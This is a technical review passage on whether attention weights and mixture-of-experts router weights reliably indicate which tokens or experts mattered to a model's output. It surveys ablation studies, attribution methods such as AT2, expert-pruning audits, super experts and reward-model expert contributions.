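Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard by asking only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, because a smaller total would have given the final layer an input unlike any in training.

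Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some support for attention as an explanation, but the effects were small. In recurrent models with a final attention layer over sentences, neither removing the top sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test documents. One reason may be that several sentences in a document can each reveal its topic, as in a question about sport.

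Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision flipped. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than random order, but ranking by gradient usually took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, meaning a network that mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it lost. Some models with attention over individual words kept their decision until most of the words were gone, so a heat map highlighting only a few words would explain those decisions poorly.

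### Why another explanation does not refute the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but challenged the adversarial ones. A binary classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 words to one number, and many weightings give the same number. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. If the model used the first set, removing the first word and rescaling the remaining weights changes the total from 1 to 0. The first word therefore influenced the model's output, even though the second set of weights gives the same total.

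Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and had searched for new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained model would produce all those alternatives. They proposed four tests that treat the model as a whole.

The simplest test checks whether attention is needed at all. They trained the same classifiers with every weight fixed at the same value, and for news topics the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, hardly fell. Changing the weights on such a task reveals little about attention in general, so they dropped the news data. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. On the diabetes data, the weights for patients without the diagnosis already differed a good deal between runs, which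 makes the adversarial differences there less impressive.

In the frozen-weight test, they imposed the attention weights from the trained recurrent model on a simpler model that handles each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, the simpler model should gain nothing from them. Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to match the original's predictions on all texts with attention as different as possible from the original's.

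| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
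| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four data sets, the simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights worked much worse on three of them. That comparison is a little unfair, because these weights came from a setting that pushed the adversary especially far from the original, and on diabetes this adversary's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690.

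On every data set, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a milder adversary that matched the original model's F1 score with attention weights that had an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original's. They concluded that this should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation, but that attention may still provide *an* explanation.

### What each side tested

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, because they tested different claims. The correlations in Jain and Wallace and the removals in Serrano and Smith both count against the ranking claim for recurrent models, and nothing in the reply overturns that evidence. The shuffling test concerns influence, and shows that in many texts the prediction hardly depended on which word had which weight. The adversarial search also shows that a heat map need not be unique, which is a problem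 only if a unique one is required.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen-weight test supports something closer to a prediction claim. It shows that the weights carry information about which words matter *for the task*, since another model can use them. A doctor's list of telling words might also have helped the simple model, even though it would have had no influence on the recurrent model. The equal-weight test measures whether a model needs learned attention when it can adapt during training, rather than what would happen if someone flattened the weights of a model already trained.

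A claim that attention explains an output now has to hold up when the attention weights are compared with equal weights, ordinary variation between training runs, and the measured effects of removal. None of these 2019 experiments used a large transformer, where there are further reasons to distrust a weight as an explanation.

### Why a large weight can contribute little

Besides being small, a value vector can point against the rest of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, size and direction in one number. If $\tilde v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector in the form in which it enters the layer's output $o$, its contribution is

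$$c_j = \alpha_j\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\, \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

The contributions sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. Take three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whose value vectors are the single numbers −0.1, 2 and 3. The output is −0.07 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.63, and dividing each term by it gives contributions of −0.11, 0.63 and 0.48. The token with 70% of the attention slightly reduces the output, and the token with 10% supplies almost half of it.

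They tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the value vectors of high-ranked or low-ranked tokens to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention predicted the damage least accurately. Multiplying it by the size of the value vector improved the predictions, and including the vector's direction improved them further. The test probably favours the measure, because it changes the same vectors that the measure is calculated from. Setting vectors to zero also has the spoofing problem that Li and Janson described.

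#### Tokens that draw attention without carrying content

The most striking mismatches involve attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is often the first token. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head that has nothing to add must still put its weight somewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that if a head puts all its weight on one token, its output is that token's value vector, so the head can add nothing only if that vector is zero. Small models trained on an artificial task of this kind learned a sink with a value vector close to zero. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers have also found small sink values in the language models BERT, LLaMA and OLMo and in an image model, although how training shrinks them is still unclear. Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute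 that sinks are merely passive. In their measurements, the sink's value vector points against those of other tokens and cancels some of what a head picks up from tokens it attends to only weakly.

Sinks cannot simply be deleted from every heat map, because the attention pattern does not show whether a sink is inert. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks among the image tokens of models that process images and text. In models where every layer can attend to the whole input, these sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% of the size of the output. Removing that contribution barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, some layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens and cannot reach the sink at the start of the text. Gemma-4's image sinks have values of ordinary size, and the same attention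 pattern does affect the output in that model.

#### Positions that no longer stand for their words

A heat map colours words, but an attention layer weights vectors that may already contain information from other words. The 2019 papers provide the best measurements of this. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith compared models with a recurrent encoder, an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words, and no encoder. The less mixing there was, the fewer items they had to remove to flip a decision. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked items at least as well as gradients did.

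A transformer repeats this mixing in every layer, so by the tenth layer the vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from much of the sentence, and a large weight on that position may reflect a different word. These measurements come from recurrent classifiers, so it is harder to say how much the mixing distorts heat maps in current models.

### Whether attention gets the direction right

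A word can matter because it pushes the model away from its answer. In a restaurant review that mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage", both phrases may receive high attention weights, but only the second supports a negative verdict. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a phrase supports the verdict or opposes it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They removed the word or image region with the highest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as the heat map implies. If confidence rose, they counted a violation. They repeated the test with the weight multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative, and with only the gradient's sign or only its size.

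| Share of violations | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying by the sign keeps the same item at the top and corrects only its direction, so the second row shows that the missing sign accounts for part of the problem. The third row, like raw attention, has no signs, yet it does at least as well as the second, so its gain must come from choosing different items, probably ones with larger effects, whose direction is easier to measure. Raw attention here therefore cannot show that an item counts against the output, and it often puts an item at the top that has little effect in either direction.

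The test counts a tiny rise in confidence as a full violation, so it doesn't show how much harm the errors would do. The models were again mostly small, and two of those that answered questions about images were transformers. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers, so they may be even more common in much deeper models.

### What newer work finds in language models

Changing attention directly in a language model has given mixed results at best. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). In OPT-1.3B, an open model, replacing prepositions with line breaks reduced the probability of a later word by 0.088 on average, and did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. They then added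 a constant to the attention logits of function tokens, which raised the attention on them by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, seemed to get worse in a 3-billion-parameter one, and showed gains and losses that roughly cancelled out in OPT.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, regardless of how much attention they receive. This fits the mixing objection, but the evidence is limited. Each LLaMA result comes from two random seeds, and they confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the effects were missing at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

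Larger gaps between weight and effect appear in models that use attention to combine the outputs of earlier layers. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compared the average weight on each source with the effect of removing it. In the feed-forward steps, the current block's output had 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original token embeddings had less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered it by 6.38. Removing another source, which had 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight, had no detectable effect.

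An attention pattern can match established knowledge even when the model's predictions don't depend on it. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity instead of text, and some of its attention heads recover known relations between genes. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked all 324 heads by how well they did this, then made the attention of the best ones uniform. This had essentially no effect on the model's score for predicting the effects of disturbing a gene, which was 0.704 with the top five heads made uniform and 0.703 with the top ten.

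### Learning which heads to trust

The usual shortcut for large models is to average attention over all layers and heads. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces outputs back to texts that an attacker may have planted, tried this as a baseline and found it worse than its own method. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that averaging works well for some models and badly for others. Their example is a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances in the text, but averaging gives it the same weight as heads that attend to words that seem unrelated to the answer.

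Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score for a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's learned coefficient. To find the coefficients, the researchers block random halves of the sources and record how the probability of the original answer changes. They then fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources follow those changes as closely as possible.

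They measured accuracy on new examples in two ways: how far the answer's log probability falls after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores rank random removals by their effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small DeepSeek reasoning model, AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

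Training takes 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the language model. Afterwards, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, whereas the separate linear models need at least 32 runs per answer for similar accuracy. The training therefore saves computation overall after roughly 2,000 answers. A developer who replaces the language model has to repeat the training.

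AT2 makes attention useful by using the weights to predict what an ablation would do, rather than treating any weight as an explanation by itself. These predictions can be checked against real ablations. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using 1,152 attention features for each pair of an image region and a stretch of reasoning. The method learns from cases in which the model's final answer was correct, so someone investigating wrong answers would want to test it on those first.

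The limits of the ablations also apply to the forecasts. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied four other attribution methods on models before and after training on some of the documents in the prompt. With LLaMA 3 8B, the rankings of the same passages before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where identical rankings would score 1. A passage's score can fall because the model has learned its contents and can answer without it, as if the prompt held a second copy that couldn't be deleted. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. But a low score is still correct as a measure of influence, since removing the passage changes little. It is wrong only when read as a sign that the passage doesn't support the answer.

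Attention can help with that second question too. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, used it to pick the documents that back up an answer, whether or not the model needed them. On data sets not used to develop the method, citations chosen by attention were at least 10% better, in relative terms, than the ones the model wrote itself. The citations chosen by attention were less reliable when the answer required complex reasoning, or when it was short and didn't repeat the document's wording, such as "yes" or "no". Combining attention with the written citations and a search engine's scores improved results in the complex cases as well.

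## Whether router weights show which expert mattered

A router weight is in one respect easier to interpret than an attention weight, because it always multiplies the output of one identifiable expert, while an attention weight may apply to a vector that mixes information from many words. If a log shows three experts with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the expert with 0.4 seems to have mattered most. Researchers have tested this kind of ranking by switching off experts and measuring how much worse the model performs.

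Much of the interest in this question comes from pruning, which means deleting whole experts to save memory. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few experts for each token, but all of them have to stay in memory. Engineers run sample text through the model, give each expert a score, such as how often the router picks it, and delete the experts with the lowest scores. The method depends on the score reflecting what the model would lose without that expert.

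### Four scores in sixty tests

Engmann and colleagues tested four scores of this kind, each computed over a whole body of text: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average router weight when selected, the size of its output, and how much its activations vary. They used three open models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers choose among 60 or 64 experts per layer. For each token, the router selects eight experts in OLMoE, four in Qwen and six in DeepSeek.

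The researchers tested four scores at five layers in three models, for a total of 60 combinations. For each combination, they ran their paired test at 200 positions in Wikipedia text, comparing the damage from silencing the highest-scoring active expert with the damage from silencing the lowest-scoring one.

None of the 60 combinations passed. The closest was the variation score in Qwen's last layer, with a standardised effect $d$ of 0.222. Its t-test met the corrected threshold of 0.0025, but the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.036, so the researchers classed it as noise. Output size, which earlier pruning research had found to be the best of 16 criteria, never had a $d$ above 0.157.

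The table summarises the published effects. Its last row shows a separate test, which used the router weight at the individual token.

| Score | Positive effects, out of 15 | Range of $d$ | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects the expert | 10 | −0.13 to 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Average router weight when selected | 8 | −0.10 to 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Size of the expert's output | 14 | −0.10 to 0.16 | 0.06 |
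| Variation in the expert's activations | 12 | −0.10 to 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Router weight at the token itself | 13 | −0.11 to 0.23 | 0.08 |

Engmann and colleagues argue that useless scores would produce this mixture of signs. That fits the average router weight, whose estimates were positive about half the time, better than it fits output size. If the 15 estimates for output size were independent, their average would be more than three standard errors above zero, so there may be a weak but real tendency. Even so, output size would put two experts in the right order only about 53 times in 100, which is too unreliable to show which expert mattered for a particular answer.

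### The weight at the token itself

A corpus average might fail only because it ignores the token in question. When the researchers ranked the active experts by their weights at that token, one of 15 tests passed the corrected threshold, which was 0.01 for this smaller set. That test was on the last layer of OLMoE, with $d = 0.231$ and a p-value of 0.0013. No effect in Qwen or DeepSeek exceeded 0.124.

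If the paired differences $D$ roughly follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.231 translates into

$$P(D > 0) = \Phi(0.231) \approx 0.59$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expert with the highest weight thus mattered more than the one with the lowest at about 59% of positions. The 95% interval for $d$ runs from 0.09 to 0.37, or from 54% to 64% of positions. This is also the easiest comparison available, between the top and the bottom of eight experts. Telling the top expert from the runner-up is presumably harder.

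The positive result on OLMoE is the audit's positive control, but it is less secure than its p-value suggests. Its Wilcoxon test gave 0.019, which misses the 0.01 threshold. It would also have failed the standard that ruled out the Qwen result, which was almost the same size.

The audit has other limits. The three models are small by current standards, and all the text came from one corpus. The researchers silenced one expert at one position and checked only the prediction at that position, so they would have missed any effect on later words. They replaced outputs with zeros, which can do damage of its own, as Li and Janson showed for GPT-2. All three models run only 7% to 13% of their experts for each token, so it remains open whether the scores work better in a model such as Mixtral, which runs two of the eight experts in each layer.

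### Why silencing an expert often does so little

A further experiment on OLMoE silenced several experts at once in a single layer, starting with the highest weight. In the layers tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which means about 8% less probability for the actual next token. If removing nearly all of a layer's active experts raises the loss so little, it hardly matters which one is removed first, and removing the top expert will look harmless under any ranking.

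In the last layer, by contrast, removing the top expert raised the average loss by 0.082, removing two raised it by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. But the median increase stayed below 0.02 even with seven experts removed. The average increase came from a minority of positions, and in the worst twentieth of positions the next token's probability fell to about 7% of its former value or less. A test of an expert on a few dozen tokens could easily miss all the positions where that expert matters.

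*MoE Lens* (2026) reports an apparently contrary finding in DeepSeekMoE. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. According to *MoE Lens*, adding only the highest-weighted expert's output to the stream closely approximates the result of adding the output of all the selected experts. This may not show that the top expert mattered most, because the residual stream appears on both sides of the comparison and could make them similar whichever expert was used. In OLMoE, keeping only the *lowest*-weighted expert also left most predictions nearly intact.

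Across Qwen's 60 experts, an expert's router weight had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.74 with how far removing the expert moved the layer's output. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since the weight multiplies the expert's output. The size of the movement was only weakly correlated with the expert's importance at the logits, from 0.08 in the first layer to 0.39. A high weight is therefore a fair sign that an expert added a lot to the activations, but later computation may cancel, replace or leave unused what it added.

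### Choosing experts and weighting them

The audit compared experts that the router had already selected. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) separated the router's selection of experts from the weights it gives them. Their main model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each of 40 layers and runs eight per token, plus a shared expert that always runs. They kept the number of routed experts at eight and changed how the model used the router's scores. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text and computer code.

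| What the model does with the router's scores | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, code |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the top eight and weights them (normal) | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Picks the top eight, weights them equally | 9.95 (+49.7%) | 3.11 (+20.3%) |
| Draws eight at random in proportion to their scores | 27.22 (+310%) | 6.09 (+135%) |
| Picks eight completely at random | 117.39 (+1,667%) | 18.69 (+623%) |

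Which experts run matters far more than how the model weights them. The same ablations on a Google model, Gemma-4-26B, gave increases on Wikipedia text of 34%, 218% and 2,436%. Equal weights do comparatively little harm partly because the normal weights are already fairly even. In Qwen3.6, the top expert gets on average 0.046 of the router's probability, and the top eight together get 0.182. After rescaling, the top weight is about 0.25, compared with an equal share of 0.125.

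These results are compatible with the audit because the comparisons differ. Chen and Yao compared selected experts with rejected ones in every layer at once, while Engmann and colleagues compared selected experts with each other in one layer at one position. The list of selected experts in a log is therefore more informative than the order of their weights. But the list doesn't show that each expert on it mattered, because the random draws replaced all eight.

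The router weights still matter, because a 49.7% rise in perplexity is not negligible and perplexity can understate the damage to a model's abilities. In one of Chen and Yao's comparisons, the setting with the best perplexity did significantly worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than the setting with the best MMLU score.

The overall scale of the weights matters too. Qwen3.6 rescales its eight weights to sum to 1, which multiplies them by about 5.5 on average. When Chen and Yao ran six experts without any rescaling, perplexity rose by 356%. When they cut the number of experts from eight to four and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.65 points. Most of that drop came from enlarging the four remaining weights. Dividing them by the total for the top 16 experts instead, which makes them smaller, reduced the drop to 0.35 points, too little for their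 test to distinguish from zero.

### Single experts with large effects

Some experts are indispensable. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, deleted three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. In the model's reasoning mode, its score on a set of competition-style mathematics problems fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached its output limit. Deleting three random experts changed almost nothing, even when they came from the same layers.

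The models Su and colleagues examined included DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in which the audit had found no reliable ranking. Deleting two of that model's experts raised perplexity from 6.31 to 10.75 and cut accuracy on school mathematics from 38% to 10%. The audit could not have found these two experts because they are in layers 3 and 4, and it tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26.

Even a test in the right layer would probably have missed these experts. Su and colleagues traced the effect to the first token of the text. In Qwen3, the router gives these experts exceptionally high scores at that token, and their extreme outputs turn it into an attention sink. Removing the experts cut the attention to the sink by roughly 90%, which disturbed the processing of every later word. The audit silenced an expert at one position and measured the prediction at that same position, so silencing an expert that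 acts at the first token but affects predictions hundreds of words later would seem to have little effect.

In this case, the router weight at the first token does identify the experts that mattered, but averaging over a corpus hides this because the first token is only one among many. A large effect also need not depend on content. The same three experts stood out in general prose, mathematics and code, so their importance doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

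#### Experts with similar weights and different effects

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of experts with similar router weights. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the start of a factual sentence, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and measured how far the logit of the right word, "Virginia", exceeded that of a wrong one, "Milan". They then added noise to the subject's vectors, which reduced this margin, and restored a single expert's contribution from the run without noise.

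Using half of their 256 facts, the researchers picked out expert 69 in layer 44. On the facts in the other half where that expert was active, restoring it recovered 0.513 of the margin on average. Restoring the active expert with the router weight closest to expert 69's recovered 0.054. Expert 69 had larger outputs, but after the researchers scaled both experts' contributions to the same size, the figures were still 0.239 and 0.051. Router weight and output size can't explain that remaining gap, so it must come from the direction in which the expert pushes the activations.

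The researchers chose expert 69 for its large effect, so the tenfold gap is not typical of pairs with similar weights. The expert accounted for about half of the effect of restoring the whole layer, and it had the largest effect of all the active experts in 53 of 115 cases. In Mixtral, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected by the same procedure did worse than the other active expert in its layer. The pair that the router chose did better than other pairs, by 0.303 on average, so the Mixtral evidence supports a claim about the pair but not about either expert alone.

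#### When a random control is too easy

Knockouts also have large effects in a much smaller model, which Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) designed for interpretability in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. The model has about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer, and each expert can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. In one of the largest effects they found, silencing the highest-weighted expert in one layer reduced the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

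In another experiment, they blocked a single expert associated with words about time, and the probability of such words fell by 34%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but the router picks only a handful of the 1,024 experts for each token, so a random one would almost never have been active. To show that the time expert was special, they would have had to compare it with others active at the same token. Blocking the experts they had picked for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

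This work and the study of super experts both silence particular experts, which supports claims about those experts' influence. Neither checks whether ranking experts by router weight would have found them. *What Gets Activated* (2026) instead changes an expert's routing score by one unit and measures the change in the output. This indicates how sensitive the model is to the score, which may differ from the effect of removing the expert.

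### Weight times output, and what pruning needs

If a large weight on a small output adds little, an obvious improvement is to multiply the two. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, work out how well this does. Deleting expert $j$ changes the layer's output at token $t$ by

$$\Delta_{j,t} = g_{j,t}\, f_{j,t} + \rho_{j,t}$$

where $g_{j,t}$ is the router weight and $f_{j,t}$ the expert's output. The remainder $\rho_{j,t}$ appears because the router calls in a replacement and rescales the other weights. Ignoring it gives a score that is cheap to compute:

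$$\hat D_j = \sum_{t\,:\,j \text{ selected}} g_{j,t}\, \lVert f_{j,t} \rVert$$

An expert's router weight times the size of its output is a good measure of what it contributes to its layer. An expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output of size 1 adds 0.5 at a token, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of size 4 adds 0.8. Across four models, choosing experts to delete by this score gave mostly the same experts as choosing them by the exact change in the layer's output, with an overlap usually near 0.95.

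The router weight is not the best guide to which experts to delete. Liu and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts in every layer, using scores computed on ordinary web text. The best results for general use came from scoring each expert by the average size, or squared size, of its output over the tokens routed to it. Neither score includes the router weight or how often the expert is selected. *REAP the Experts* (2025) had already averaged over only the tokens routed to each expert, to separate the expert's effect from how often it is selected, but kept the router weight in its score.

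| Coding score of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Scores from web text | Scores from code |
|---|---|---|
| No experts deleted | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Deleted by frequency of selection | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Deleted by weight × output size, averaged | 0.599 | 0.852 |
| Deleted by output size, averaged | 0.868 | 0.871 |

Pruning experts by how often the router selected them on web text destroyed the model's ability to write code, presumably because the experts it needs for code seldom run on ordinary prose. The same method worked almost perfectly when the sample text was code. Selection frequencies and router weights describe what the router did on the sample text, so they are informative when that text resembles the intended use. Liu and colleagues found that including them often helps when pruning a model for a single known purpose.

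This complicates the suggestion in Engmann and colleagues' audit that common pruning methods succeed because redundancy makes most selection criteria interchangeable. That fits the results of silencing experts at one token in OLMoE's earlier layers, but in Qwen3 the choice of criterion made the difference between a coding score of zero and almost no loss. In OLMoE, deleting a quarter of the experts in every layer, chosen using web text, cut the score on school mathematics from 0.682 to 0.208 with the best criterion and to 0.033 with frequency. Silencing an expert for one token may do little harm because the other layers and the neighbouring positions are intact, but deleting experts in every layer for every token removes those backups.

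Scoring experts one at a time also ignores overlap between them, as leave-one-out scores do with duplicate passages. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) therefore jointly chooses which experts to keep, so an expert's value depends on which others stay. *SHAPE* (2026) instead estimates Shapley values for the experts.

### Reward models, where the sum is the answer

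In a language model, dozens of layers may transform what an expert adds before it reaches the output. Some reward models have no such gap. A reward model scores possible responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model towards the responses that people prefer. In the mixture-of-experts version, a router reads the prompt $x$ and assigns a weight $\pi_k(x)$ to each expert. Each expert scores the response $y$, and the reward is the weighted sum:

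$$r(x, y) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x, y)$$

To see which expert decided between responses A and B, take each expert's score for A minus its score for B, and multiply by the router weight. Suppose there are three experts:

| | Router weight | Score difference, A − B | Contribution | Total without this expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
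| Expert 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.13 |

The contributions add up to −0.10, so the model prefers B. Expert 1 has 70% of the weight and slightly favours A. Expert 2 has only 20%, but it is the only expert whose removal reverses the preference. Rescaling the remaining weights after removing an expert would not change the sign of the total. The router weights are also the same for every response to this prompt, so they cannot by themselves show why the model prefers one response to another.

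Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, build a method called Contribution-Contrast on this calculation. For a response $y_w$ that people preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected, the size of expert $k$'s contribution is

$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\, \big|\, r_k(x, y_w) - r_k(x, y_l)\, \big|$$

One method describes an expert by collecting the ten response pairs with the largest $c_k$ and asking a language model to summarise what they have in common. Earlier work used the prompts with the highest router weights instead. Those prompts tend to show which topics an expert receives, but not which responses it favours.

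They tested the method on a reward model with 20 experts, trained on preferences from the discussion site Reddit. Using one trained model, they ranked the response pairs for each expert by router weight, by score difference alone, and by contribution, and examined the top-ranked pairs:

| How the pairs were ranked | Expert and full model prefer the same response | Expert agrees with people | Removing the expert reverses the decision |
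|---|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 77.9% | 64.2% | 8.3% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 64.9% | 7.5% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 78.9% | 7.9% |

Contribution does best on agreement with the full model and with people. Some of its lead in the first column is built in, because an expert that supplies a large part of a sum will usually have the same sign as the sum. An expert can also agree with the full model without having much influence on its decisions. When the researchers trained the model without the terms that push experts to differ, the experts became near-copies of one another. They agreed with the full model 99.8% of the time, but removing one reversed only 0.02% of decisions.

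Only the last column involves an intervention, and there the advantage disappears, with router weight slightly ahead. The three figures differ by less than a percentage point, which is too little to rank the methods when the reversal rate for contribution ranged from 0.06% to 7.9% between models with 10 and 20 experts. Wang and colleagues report a large lead for contribution, 7.9% against 1.3% for router weight, when each method has a model trained to suit it. But that comparison changes both the model and the ranking method, and on a second base model the older approach had the higher reversal rate, 9.7% against 7.9%.

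The arithmetic suggests why the largest contributions need not produce the most reversals. Removing an expert reverses a decision only if its contribution has the same sign as the total and is larger in magnitude. With contributions of 0.50, 0.30 and −0.10, the total is 0.70, and the decision survives the loss of the largest one. With 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01, the total is 0.01, and removing the expert with a contribution of 0.03 reverses it. The pairs with the largest contributions probably include many clear-cut decisions in which other experts' contributions have the same sign. An auditor examining a single decision doesn't need a ranking and can subtract an expert's contribution from the total to see exactly whether the decision depended on it.

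## Whether routing shows what an expert is for

An expert can matter a great deal without having a purpose anyone could name. The three super experts in Qwen3, for example, were just as important in general prose as in mathematics and code. Even so, people often treat the router's choice as a label for the text. If the hospital's log shows that a token went to expert 17, which someone has called "the medical expert", they may conclude that the model treated the token as medical text.

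Saying what an expert is for is a role claim, and it is only as reliable as the label given to the expert. During 2026, researchers gave several different answers about what experts specialise in.

### Subject areas

Some evidence supports the natural view that experts divide the work by subject. Lasy and colleagues mention three earlier findings. Engineers can delete half of a model's experts and keep most of its ability to write code, some multilingual models have experts that run mainly on particular languages, and switching off a small set of experts can turn a model's refusals on or off. These findings show that certain experts are involved in a language or task, but they don't rule out that the same experts do other work too.

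To see whether experts keep to a subject, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. The text came from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal documents and computer code. For each expert $E_i$ and collection $u$, they calculated

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

which is the collection's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. If each collection had its own dedicated experts, most of these values would be near zero and a few would be very high. Instead, most were close to 1, although a few experts did strongly prefer code or scientific papers. The test would miss experts for subjects that cut across the collections.

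A clearer division appears among the individual neurons inside experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by how much it adds to the layer's output, taking the router weight into account. They picked the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of nine kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

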